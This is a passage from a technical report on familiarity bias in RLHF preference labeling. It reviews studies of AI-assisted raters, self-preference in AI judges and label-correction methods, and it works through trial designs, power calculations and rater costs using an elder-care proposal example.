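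The 800 preference pairs, from a dataset called AttuneBench, come closest to ordinary preference data. The reference answer is the choice of the person who had the original conversation. In one pair, a user asks whether music can have bad effects, for example on hormones. Both replies make the same four points, but one ends by asking whether these effects resemble what the user saw in a movie, while the other adds a generic introduction and conclusion. The user and all three unassisted raters preferred the reply with the question. Sonnet and Gemini preferred the generic reply, as did all six raters who had help from one of them. The same split occurred for a pair about writing for streaming services, where the assisted raters chose a reply that opened with stock reassurance.

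This looks very much like AI help pushing raters toward the conventional answer, but Shi and colleagues selected these pairs as striking examples and did not measure familiarity. The assisted raters weren't clearly mistaken either. They hadn't seen the earlier conversation, where the movie had presumably come up, so a question about it looked like an error. On the 412 pairs in the test set, raters matched the user's choice 46% of the time without help and 50% with Sonnet's suggestions, both close to chance. The reference answers for these pairs are therefore little use for judging whether help made raters better or worse.

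The choice between care homes and a time bank has no reference answer, so the effect from this study that could apply here is raters shifting toward the model's view.

### Verdicts, evidence and effort

Some forms of help mislead raters more than others. Jain and colleagues asked raters to check whether sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers showed different parts of this output to separate groups, which averaged 72 people. They focused on 280 sentences where the assistant was unsure and was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 69% for raters without help.

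| What raters saw | Effect when the assistant was right | Effect when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | None detected | None detected |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Helped | None detected |
| Verdict alone | Helped | Not significantly harmful |
| Verdict and confidence | Helped | Harmful |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Helped | Harmful |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | None detected | None detected |

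Raters over-relied on the assistant, doing worse with wrong advice than with none, when its verdict came with evidence and reasoning or with a confidence score. Over-reliance was not statistically significant with a verdict alone, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups this small. Quoted evidence without a verdict, which leaves raters free to draw their own conclusions, worked best. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right. When the assistant was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it.

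The pair of opposite arguments is the closest this experiment comes to a critique of both options. It prevented over-reliance but gave no benefit, and Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored it. Balancing a critique could therefore prevent over-reliance by leading raters to ignore it, which would also stop it from helping them.

The effect of help also changed with practice. By a later round, the same pool of raters had raised their accuracy without help from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Quoted evidence then gave no significant benefit on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. Critiques that help early in a labeling contract may therefore need to be changed or removed as raters improve.

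Effort matters too, because accepting a suggestion is usually less work than rejecting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a value "according to the AI", and asked whether the value was correct. The researchers had planted errors in some values. Half the participants had to type in the right number whenever they marked a value as wrong. This group missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no consistent effect. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

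All the participants saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestions influenced them. It does show that a form shouldn't make disagreeing more work than agreeing. If raters have to explain themselves only when they disagree with a critique, some will accept it to save time. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of errors that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. Raters who are new to time banks would probably catch a garbled sentence in a critique more often than a false claim about how the credits work.

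Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much AI suggestions influence raters on a task without a single right answer. They asked 410 people to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. In the comparison group, which saw no suggestions, a majority of the five raters per excerpt applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When raters saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data was assigned to 4 of 200 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. Raters with suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster.

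Choosing a theme resembles choosing between care homes and a time bank more than checking a fact does, so this result may be the better guide to how strongly a model's opinion can influence raters. But the suggestions were finished answers, and a critique without a verdict should influence raters less, though how much less is unknown.

Suggestions also made raters agree with each other more. All five raters applied the same GPT-4 label 8% of the time without suggestions and 28% to 38% of the time with them. This agreement can cancel the benefit of a diverse pool, though a developer might take it as a sign of better data. In the previous section's example, F won 63% of the time in one group and 49% in another whose members knew time banks. If both groups move halfway toward a critic with $t = 0.6$, the shares become 64% and 57%, and most of what the second group added to the data is lost.

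### Whether AI judges favor predictable text

The harm a critic does depends on its own leaning, $t$. Researchers have mostly studied such leanings in AI judges, so it is an inference that a model's critiques lean the same way as its scores.

Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that AI judges give low-perplexity text higher scores than people do, whether or not the judge wrote it. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text and equals $e^{-\bar{\ell}}$, where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token, so low perplexity means high typicality. Wataoka and Takahashi argue that GPT-4 favors its own writing because that writing has low perplexity under the model. Human ratings already favor typical text, as the estimates of $\alpha$ showed, so an AI critic with a stronger preference for it would add to raters' familiarity bias.

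Results are similar for creative writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares human and AI ratings of 200 short stories, 100 by people and 100 by AI models. Human readers and an AI judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without being told who had written them. For novelty, the readers gave the human stories an average of 3.03 and the AI stories 3.18, a difference that wasn't significant. The AI judge gave the human stories 4.20 and the AI stories 4.90, and it gave every AI story full marks for originality.

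The less predictable a story was to the judge model, the lower the model tended to score it on all eleven qualities, including novelty and surprise. Readers' scores showed the same pattern, but only weakly. As with $\alpha$, these correlations may partly reflect other qualities that accompany predictability, such as smoothness.

Other studies suggest that familiarity explains only part of AI judges' preferences. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favored their own texts even among the quarter most predictable to them, clearly on a programming test and barely on a medical one. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), changing only the stated author of a text changed its score, which predictability can't explain because the text stayed the same. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gave a judge pairs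 with one answer in English and one in another language. Its choices followed predictability only weakly, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4, and it favored English even when predictability was equal.

### Whether training strengthens the taste

Training makes a model's writing more typical. If it also teaches the model to reward typical writing, each new generation of critics could favor conventional answers more than the last. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

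Each copy wrote very short stories for ten prompts. The researchers used the untrained base model of the other family to measure the stories' surprise, the negative of $\bar{\ell}$. Stories by the trained OLMo-2 copies were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token than stories by their base model, and those by the trained Zephyr copies were 24% to 25% less surprising than their base model's.

Each copy then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models often can't follow instructions, so the researchers didn't ask for a written verdict. They showed the model two stories, A and B, followed by an unfinished sentence about which was better, and read off the probability it gave to each letter as the next word. They did this in both orders and averaged the results. Then they fitted the equation

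$$p = a + b\,(s_1 - s_2) + c\,\ln\frac{L_1}{L_2}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge picks the first story, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the stories' surprise per token, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are their lengths. If $b$ is negative, the judge prefers the more predictable of two equally long stories.

The value of $b$ is uninformative if the model can't judge stories at all, so the researchers checked each judge's competence by having it compare intact stories with copies whose words were in random order. To pass, a judge had to prefer the intact story at least 80% of the time, with a confidence interval entirely above 50%. Every judge passed when asked which story was better.

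According to the best estimates, no trained copy's preference for the more predictable story, when acting as a judge, grew by as much as one percentage point. The true growth could be larger, because there were only ten prompts. To find out how much larger, the researchers redrew the set of prompts at random 5,000 times and refitted the base and trained judges each time. For the final OLMo-2 judge, the 95% upper bound on the growth was 0.060 per unit of surprise. In the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps in surprise, the stories differed by at least 0.82 units. At a gap of 0.82 units, the bound was about 5 percentage points ($0.060 \times 0.82 \approx 0.05$). For an average pair, it was 2.7 points.

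This bound limits only how much later training added to the preference for typical text. The OLMo-2 base model already favored the more predictable story by about 2.6 points on an average pair, and the data don't rule out that later training doubled this. Zephyr's estimates mostly leaned slightly the other way. A critic could therefore prefer typical text because of its pretraining on ordinary text, much as reward models inherit values from their base models.

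Other tendencies changed more, and the trained judges became more sensitive to the order of the stories when asked which was "more creative". The average gap between a judge's probabilities in the two orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr. On the same question, both families also came to favor longer stories more strongly. When asked which story was "better", Zephyr again shifted toward longer stories, but OLMo-2 shifted toward shorter ones.

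Every trained copy also failed the competence check when asked about creativity, and one Zephyr copy preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time. Larger models may not have this problem, but a developer who asks a critic to look for "creative" proposals should run a similar check.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to build pairs that were equal in quality and differed only in predictability. Raising the randomness of the writing made the stories less predictable, but some contradicted themselves. Picking the less predictable of the ordinary stories caused the same problem. When the two researchers read eight pairs blind, they preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that marks down surprising text is therefore sometimes right.

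### Designing a critique for the elder-care pair

These experiments suggest several ways to write and display critiques. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on familiarity bias in preference data.

The critic should examine both options and answer the same practical questions about each. If it lists four faults for the time bank and one for the care homes, it will in effect tell raters which option to prefer. Since order and length can sway AI judges, the developer should have the critic read the responses in both orders and keep the two critiques about equally long. The results with opposing arguments in the fact-checking experiment suggest that raters may skip a balanced critique, so it should be short and specific.

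The critique should also leave out any verdict, overall score or confidence level. The direct evidence for this rule comes from fact-checking, not preference ratings, and following it doesn't guarantee neutrality. In the pair about writing for streaming services, one of Gemini's smaller questions was which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy and detail, and Gemini had already filled in the generic reply as the answer. The choice of questions can therefore steer a rater as effectively as naming a winner. *DxHF* (2025) is more restrained. It breaks each response into short, simple claims and keeps the original text in view, which helps raters read the responses but leaves the judging to them.

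A critique for the elder-care pair might read:

> The care-home proposal provides staff day and night, so someone can respond when a resident falls. It omits the cost of a place and the waiting time. The time-bank proposal lets people stay in their own homes and get help from neighbors. It does not specify who provides care at night or what happens if too few people volunteer.

A critic biased toward the familiar might instead write that care homes are a proven solution and the time bank is an interesting but untested idea. A rater could not check either claim against the text. The developer can test for this bias by giving the critic the version of the prompt in which the town has run a time bank for thirty years. If the critic still calls the time bank untested, that description comes from its bias rather than from the prompt.

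Raters should make a first choice before they see any critique, and a second one afterward. Shi and colleagues propose testing this because earlier research found that people rely less on AI advice when they have to decide for themselves first. Recording the first choice also lets the developer measure the critic's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a correct initial judgment. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate.

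With preference pairs, the developer can count how many raters switch after reading a critique, and in which direction. Some raters will switch for no particular reason, so a comparison group should reread the responses and choose again without a critique. Some raters may also be reluctant to change their first choice, which would hide part of a good critique's benefit. The developer could check for this with another group that sees the critique from the start.

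The last choice is to use critics from different model families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier studies showing that judges tend to favor text from models related to them, so the critic shouldn't come from the family that wrote the responses. Using a second family also lets the developer compare how different critics affect raters. Suppose three random groups of raters all start with F at 59%. After a second look, F is still at 59% in the group without a critique, but at 51% in the group that read critic A and 57% in the group that read critic B. The six-point difference between A and B comes from the critics, since everything else was the same.

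If both critics had produced 51%, they might have taught raters the same useful facts, or they might share a leaning. A shared leaning is possible because Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the items that Sonnet and Gemini got right, compared with 0.41 between people and the models, so two critics are less independent than a critic and a person. Someone who has run a time bank and someone who has managed a care home could each check a sample of the critiques for faults that both models overlook.

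The developer should store the choices each rater makes before and after reading the critique. If the critic later turns out to favor care homes, the first choices are still usable. If labels were collected only after a critique, they would reflect its influence, and no later analysis could fully remove it.

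## Testing a protocol and weighing it against later correction

Instructions and critiques might reduce familiarity bias, but most of the evidence for both comes from other tasks. A developer could test both in one trial with its own raters. It could also keep the ordinary protocol and correct the labels or the reward model afterwards, which takes less of the raters' time but requires knowing more about the bias in advance.

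### A trial with four groups

Software assigns each rater at random to one of four groups. Every group sees the responses in random order and uses a form with nothing preselected and with options for "about equal" and "I cannot judge". The first group gets no other help, the second gets a balanced instruction like the one for the elder-care pair, the third gets critiques, and the fourth gets both. The software should assign raters to groups, rather than single pairs, because someone who has just written down the advantages of a time bank may keep thinking that way on the next pair.

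In most pairs, reviewers who know the subject consider the two responses equally good, but one is more typical. The developer can then estimate the typicality coefficient for all four groups at once:

$$\ln\frac{P(F)}{P(U)} = (\alpha + \alpha_I I + \alpha_C C + \alpha_{IC} IC)(\bar{\ell}_F - \bar{\ell}_U) + s\,k$$

$I$ is 1 for raters who had the instruction and $C$ is 1 for raters who had critiques; otherwise they are 0. As before, $\bar{\ell}$ is typicality per token and $s\,k$ is the effect of position. A negative $\alpha_I$ means that the instruction reduced raters' preference for typical text, and $\alpha_{IC}$ measures whether the two changes together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Because $\alpha$ mostly reflects wording, the trial also needs pairs in which the two texts propose different arrangements, such as care homes and a time bank. For these pairs, the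 developer asks raters beforehand how well they know each arrangement and uses the difference in familiarity in place of the difference in typicality.

A smaller $\alpha$ doesn't prove that a protocol worked, because carelessness also lowers $\alpha$. Suppose a protocol tires raters so much that all their leanings affect their choices half as strongly. Their $\alpha$ falls from 0.57 to 0.285, but they also do worse on control pairs like those for testing instructions, where one response has a serious flaw. They choose the sound response 62% of the time instead of 73%.

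Half of the control pairs should have the flaw in the unfamiliar response and half in the familiar one. Removing the bias moves accuracy on the two kinds of pairs in opposite directions, so the developer should check the average accuracy across both. A protocol succeeds if $\alpha$ falls without going clearly below zero and average accuracy doesn't drop by more than a margin set in advance, such as 5 percentage points.

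Control pairs matter most in the critique groups. In one item from Shi and colleagues, about the reasons given for a trade, all three raters without help answered correctly, while all three who saw an AI's suggestions answered wrongly, though with less confidence. Some control pairs should therefore contain a flaw that the critic overlooks.

A few weeks later, all the raters judge some of the pairs again using the plain form. If the critique group still favors familiar responses less, its raters have probably kept something they learned. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which had people rate how similar two responses were, repeated pairs after a delay with the order reversed. It also included pairs of identical responses to check attention. A preference trial could do the same, with "about equal" as the right answer.

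Many raters will change their minds under any protocol. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, returning participants chose the same response in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. Pairs matched on quality should produce many slight preferences, and therefore many reversals, so the developer should compare each group's $\alpha$ on the two occasions rather than count reversals.

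### How many pairs the trial needs

The published estimate gives a starting point. Zhang and colleagues found an $\alpha$ of 0.57 with a standard error of 0.073 from 6,874 pairs. If two groups each judge that many similar pairs, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{0.073^2 + 0.073^2} \approx 0.103$$

Halving $\alpha$ would lower it by 0.285, or 2.76 standard errors. The usual test requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. The measured difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of one standard error, so it would pass the test about 79% of the time.

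A reduction of 30% is only 0.171. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84), so the standard error of the difference must be $0.171/2.80 \approx 0.061$, or about 0.043 in each group. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, which gives

$$6{,}874 \times \left(\frac{0.073}{0.043}\right)^2 \approx 20{,}000$$

| Reduction in $\alpha$ | Difference to detect | Pairs per group for 80% power |
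|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.285 | 7,100 |
| 30% | 0.171 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 0.114 | 44,000 |

Comparing each of the three new protocols with the plain one increases the risk of a false success. A standard correction for three comparisons raises the z-score needed for significance from 1.96 to 2.39, and detecting a halving of the bias then takes about 9,400 pairs per group. The four-group design can recover some of the lost statistical power if the effects of the instruction and the critiques add together. The developer can then compare both groups that had the instruction with both that didn't, which doubles the sample on each side. Ruling out a 5-point loss of accuracy takes about 970 control judgments per group.

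These figures depend on how the pairs overlap. With the same spread of typicality, 6,874 independent pairs would give a standard error of about 0.041. The published error is almost twice as large, probably because many of the pairs share a prompt or a response. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs, the error fell only to 0.048. It would have fallen to 0.036 if it had shrunk with the square root of the number of pairs, though the comparison is rough because that regression also included correctness. A trial should therefore add new prompts instead of forming more pairs from the old ones.

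Clustering by rater can matter more, because some people lean toward typical text much more than others. Suppose $\alpha$ varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the published error includes none of this variation. If each rater judges 30 pairs, a group of 6,874 pairs has 229 raters. The extra error is $0.5/\sqrt{229} \approx 0.033$, and the power to detect a halving falls from 79% to 71%. If each rater judges 300 pairs, the group has only 23 raters, the extra error is about 0.10, and the power is 35%. More pairs from the same 23 people would help little, so a developer should recruit more raters before giving each one more work.

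### How working conditions affect the result

Raters in one group may also be under stress at the same time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful or distressing work changes what raters prefer. They predict that strained raters will increasingly favor responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation.

Suppose 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose one kind of response. The overall share of choices going to that kind rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the shift. This shift adds about 0.12 to the score gap. With a drift penalty $\beta$ of 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of that kind of response by $e^{0.12/0.1} \approx 3.3$.

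Shared conditions also make the labels less informative, as group discussion does. In another of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

All of these inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from raters, and they point out that nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who label preference data. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. They make five predictions, one of which can't be tested without companies' private records. They also propose a pilot study with 200 prompts and three versions of an open model. The pilot would test whether their measures of emotional style in AI responses are reliable, but it couldn't show that strained raters caused the style.

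Their hypothesis isn't about familiarity either, but strain could plausibly increase familiarity bias, since people rely more on ease of reading when they lack time or motivation. Short sessions may be safe, since *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) found that ratings stayed stable over 20 comparisons, even though people worked faster toward the end. This is weak evidence about contracts lasting weeks.

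A trial can guard against these problems by spreading all four groups across every vendor and shift. If one vendor handled all the critiques, the effects of its working conditions would look like effects of the critiques. The developer should also record session lengths, breaks and how many distressing prompts each rater has recently seen, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest as indirect measures of strain.

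The trial also needs to account for changes in hourly pay. If the instruction lengthens a task from four minutes to seven and the payment per task stays the same, hourly pay drops from $20 to about $11, and the trial may measure the effect of that pay cut.

### Trusting some labels less

Instead of changing the protocol, a developer can reduce the influence of labels that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask an AI judge how likely it is that bias influenced each choice. They turn that probability, $D$, into a weight:

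$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

The threshold $\theta$ is the value of $D$ at which the weight $\lambda$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, $\theta$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30, so a label with $D = 0.2$ kept almost its full weight and one with $D = 0.5$ had a weight of about 0.05. During training, $\lambda$ multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a label with a low $\lambda$ barely changes the scores.

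Horter and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions designed to trigger errors such as anchoring. They simulated the labels so that three out of four favored the biased answer. The model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before training, 1.8% after training with the usual fixed weight, and 67.6% after training with variable weights.

The method worked only where the judge could recognize the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types that it detected less than 55% of the time. The researchers also needed 20 annotated examples of each bias to correct the judge's systematic mistakes. An AI judge that favors predictable text might be poor at spotting familiarity bias.

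Unlike the questions in this experiment, the elder-care pair has no right answer. Suppose F and U are equally good, 59 of 100 raters choose F, and the judge gives each vote for F a weight of 0.05 while leaving votes for U at full weight. The best-fitting scores then give U a 93% chance of winning, so the correction replaces a modest bias with a much larger one in the opposite direction. A weight of $41/59$, about 0.69, would produce a tie, but to choose it a developer would already have to know that the responses are equally good.

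Reducing the weight of labels on both sides equally doesn't help, because it leaves the balance of votes unchanged. In a smaller experiment, Horter and colleagues lowered each label's weight according to how likely the question was to cause bias, whichever answer the label favored. The model was right 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed weight.

### Adding counterexamples

Another approach keeps the original labels and adds new pairs that teach the reward model to ignore a feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this approach on length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers looked for preference pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. Each new pair labels the original chosen response as better than the rewritten one, so the reward model learns not to prefer a worse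 answer because it contains jargon.

With 500 to 1,000 counterexamples for each feature, the rate at which reward models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. The gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement with people fell by about 23 and 17 points. For length it fell by 3.4 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. It rose by about 4 points for both list formatting and sycophancy, although these increases could also be chance. The models had not been overvaluing either of these two features compared with people, and the counterexamples made them value both even less. Adding the feature to the winning response in some pairs might prevent such overcorrection,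 because the feature would then appear in both winning and losing responses.

This method could work for familiar wording. A model could rewrite the weaker of two time-bank proposals in stock phrases, and the reward model would learn that stock phrases don't make up for a missing plan. The method is much harder to use for familiar arrangements, because rewriting a time-bank proposal as a care-home proposal also changes its merits.

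*RewardExplainer* (2026) reduces the need to name the bias beforehand by first searching for features that a reward model favors. It then makes similar counterexamples and keeps only those where an AI judge still rates the original winner as better and finds the feature only in the loser. This selection again depends on the judge's own preferences.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights existing training pairs to reduce a reward model's errors on a benchmark. It estimates how giving each pair more weight would affect those errors, then uses the estimates to choose the weights. To reduce familiarity bias this way, the developer would need a benchmark in which familiar responses are often the worse ones.

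Deleting suspect pairs is a cruder correction. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that removing pairs affected by a formatting bias only partly reduced the bias and substantially lowered performance on a general benchmark.

### Judgments that no correction can recover

All of these corrections use the choices raters made, but some raters never formed a judgment to correct. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 raters split evenly, but the 30 who didn't understand the time bank favored F enough to give it an overall lead of 59 to 41.

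Suppose a good critique would have helped those 30 raters understand the proposal. In one town, 20 of them would have chosen U because residents could stay at home, and U would have won 55 to 45. In another town, 20 would have chosen F because nobody had promised to cover the nights, and F would have won 55 to 45. Without the critique, both towns produce the same 59 to 41 split, so any correction that uses only these labels must give the same answer for both. If the developer knows which 30 raters didn't understand the proposal, it can remove their votes and get an even split, but it still can't learn what they would have thought if they had understood it.

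The methods therefore need different knowledge in advance:

| Method | What the developer must know |
|---|---|
| Changing the protocol | What raters need in order to judge, such as who provides care at night |
| Trusting some labels less | Which choices are biased, and how strongly |
| Adding counterexamples | Which feature attracts raters, and how to add it without improving the response |
| Reweighting pairs | Correct answers for pairs where familiarity and quality conflict |

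### Rater minutes per usable label

A label is usable if the rater passed the quality checks and didn't answer "I cannot judge". Ordinary chatbot comparisons can be quick, and Broukhim and colleagues measured 79 seconds for text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* allowed three to four minutes for a choice with a written reason. The elder-care proposals take some thought, so the estimate below assumes four minutes for the plain form, plus guesses of three more minutes for the instruction's written reasons and two more for reading a critique and choosing again.

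Quality checks remove 15% of judgments, close to the 151 of 972 that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded. Among the remaining judgments, 30% of raters cannot judge the pair without a critique and 10% cannot judge it with one. These shares are also guesses, and are assumed to be the same with or without the instruction.

| Procedure | Minutes per judgment | Usable | Minutes per usable label |
|---|---|---|---|
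| Random order only | 4 | 59.5% | 6.7 |
| Balanced instruction | 7 | 59.5% | 11.8 |
| Critique | 6 | 76.5% | 7.8 |
| Instruction and critique | 9 | 76.5% | 11.8 |
| Random order, some labels trusted less | 4 | 59.5% | 6.8 |
| Random order, counterexamples added | 4 | 59.5% | 6.9 |

The last two rows divide the human time spent on correction across 10,000 usable labels. The first is based on 20 minutes for each of 20 examples used to calibrate the judge, and the second on two minutes to check each of 1,000 counterexamples. The table leaves out computing costs and the time experts spend checking critiques.

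A critique makes each judgment take 50% longer but adds only 17% to the rater time needed per usable label, because more raters can judge the pair. If the critique helped nobody, each usable label would take 10.1 minutes of rater time. The instruction adds time mainly because raters have to write, so a developer could ask for written reasons on only some of the pairs.

At these rates, collecting 7,100 usable labels in each of the four groups would take about 4,500 hours, or $90,000 at $20 an hour. Enough labels to detect a 30% reduction would cost about $250,000. Control pairs, repeats and vendor fees would add to these costs.

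Correction takes little more time than ordinary rating, but it lacks information that a better protocol can supply. A developer could therefore collect a random tenth of the labels with critiques and the rest on the plain form, which would take an average of 6.8 minutes per usable label. If F won 59% of the time on the plain form and 50% with critiques, the difference would suggest how far to correct the other labels on elder care. But that difference would include the effect of the critic's own leaning, and the correction might not fit pairs about school buses.
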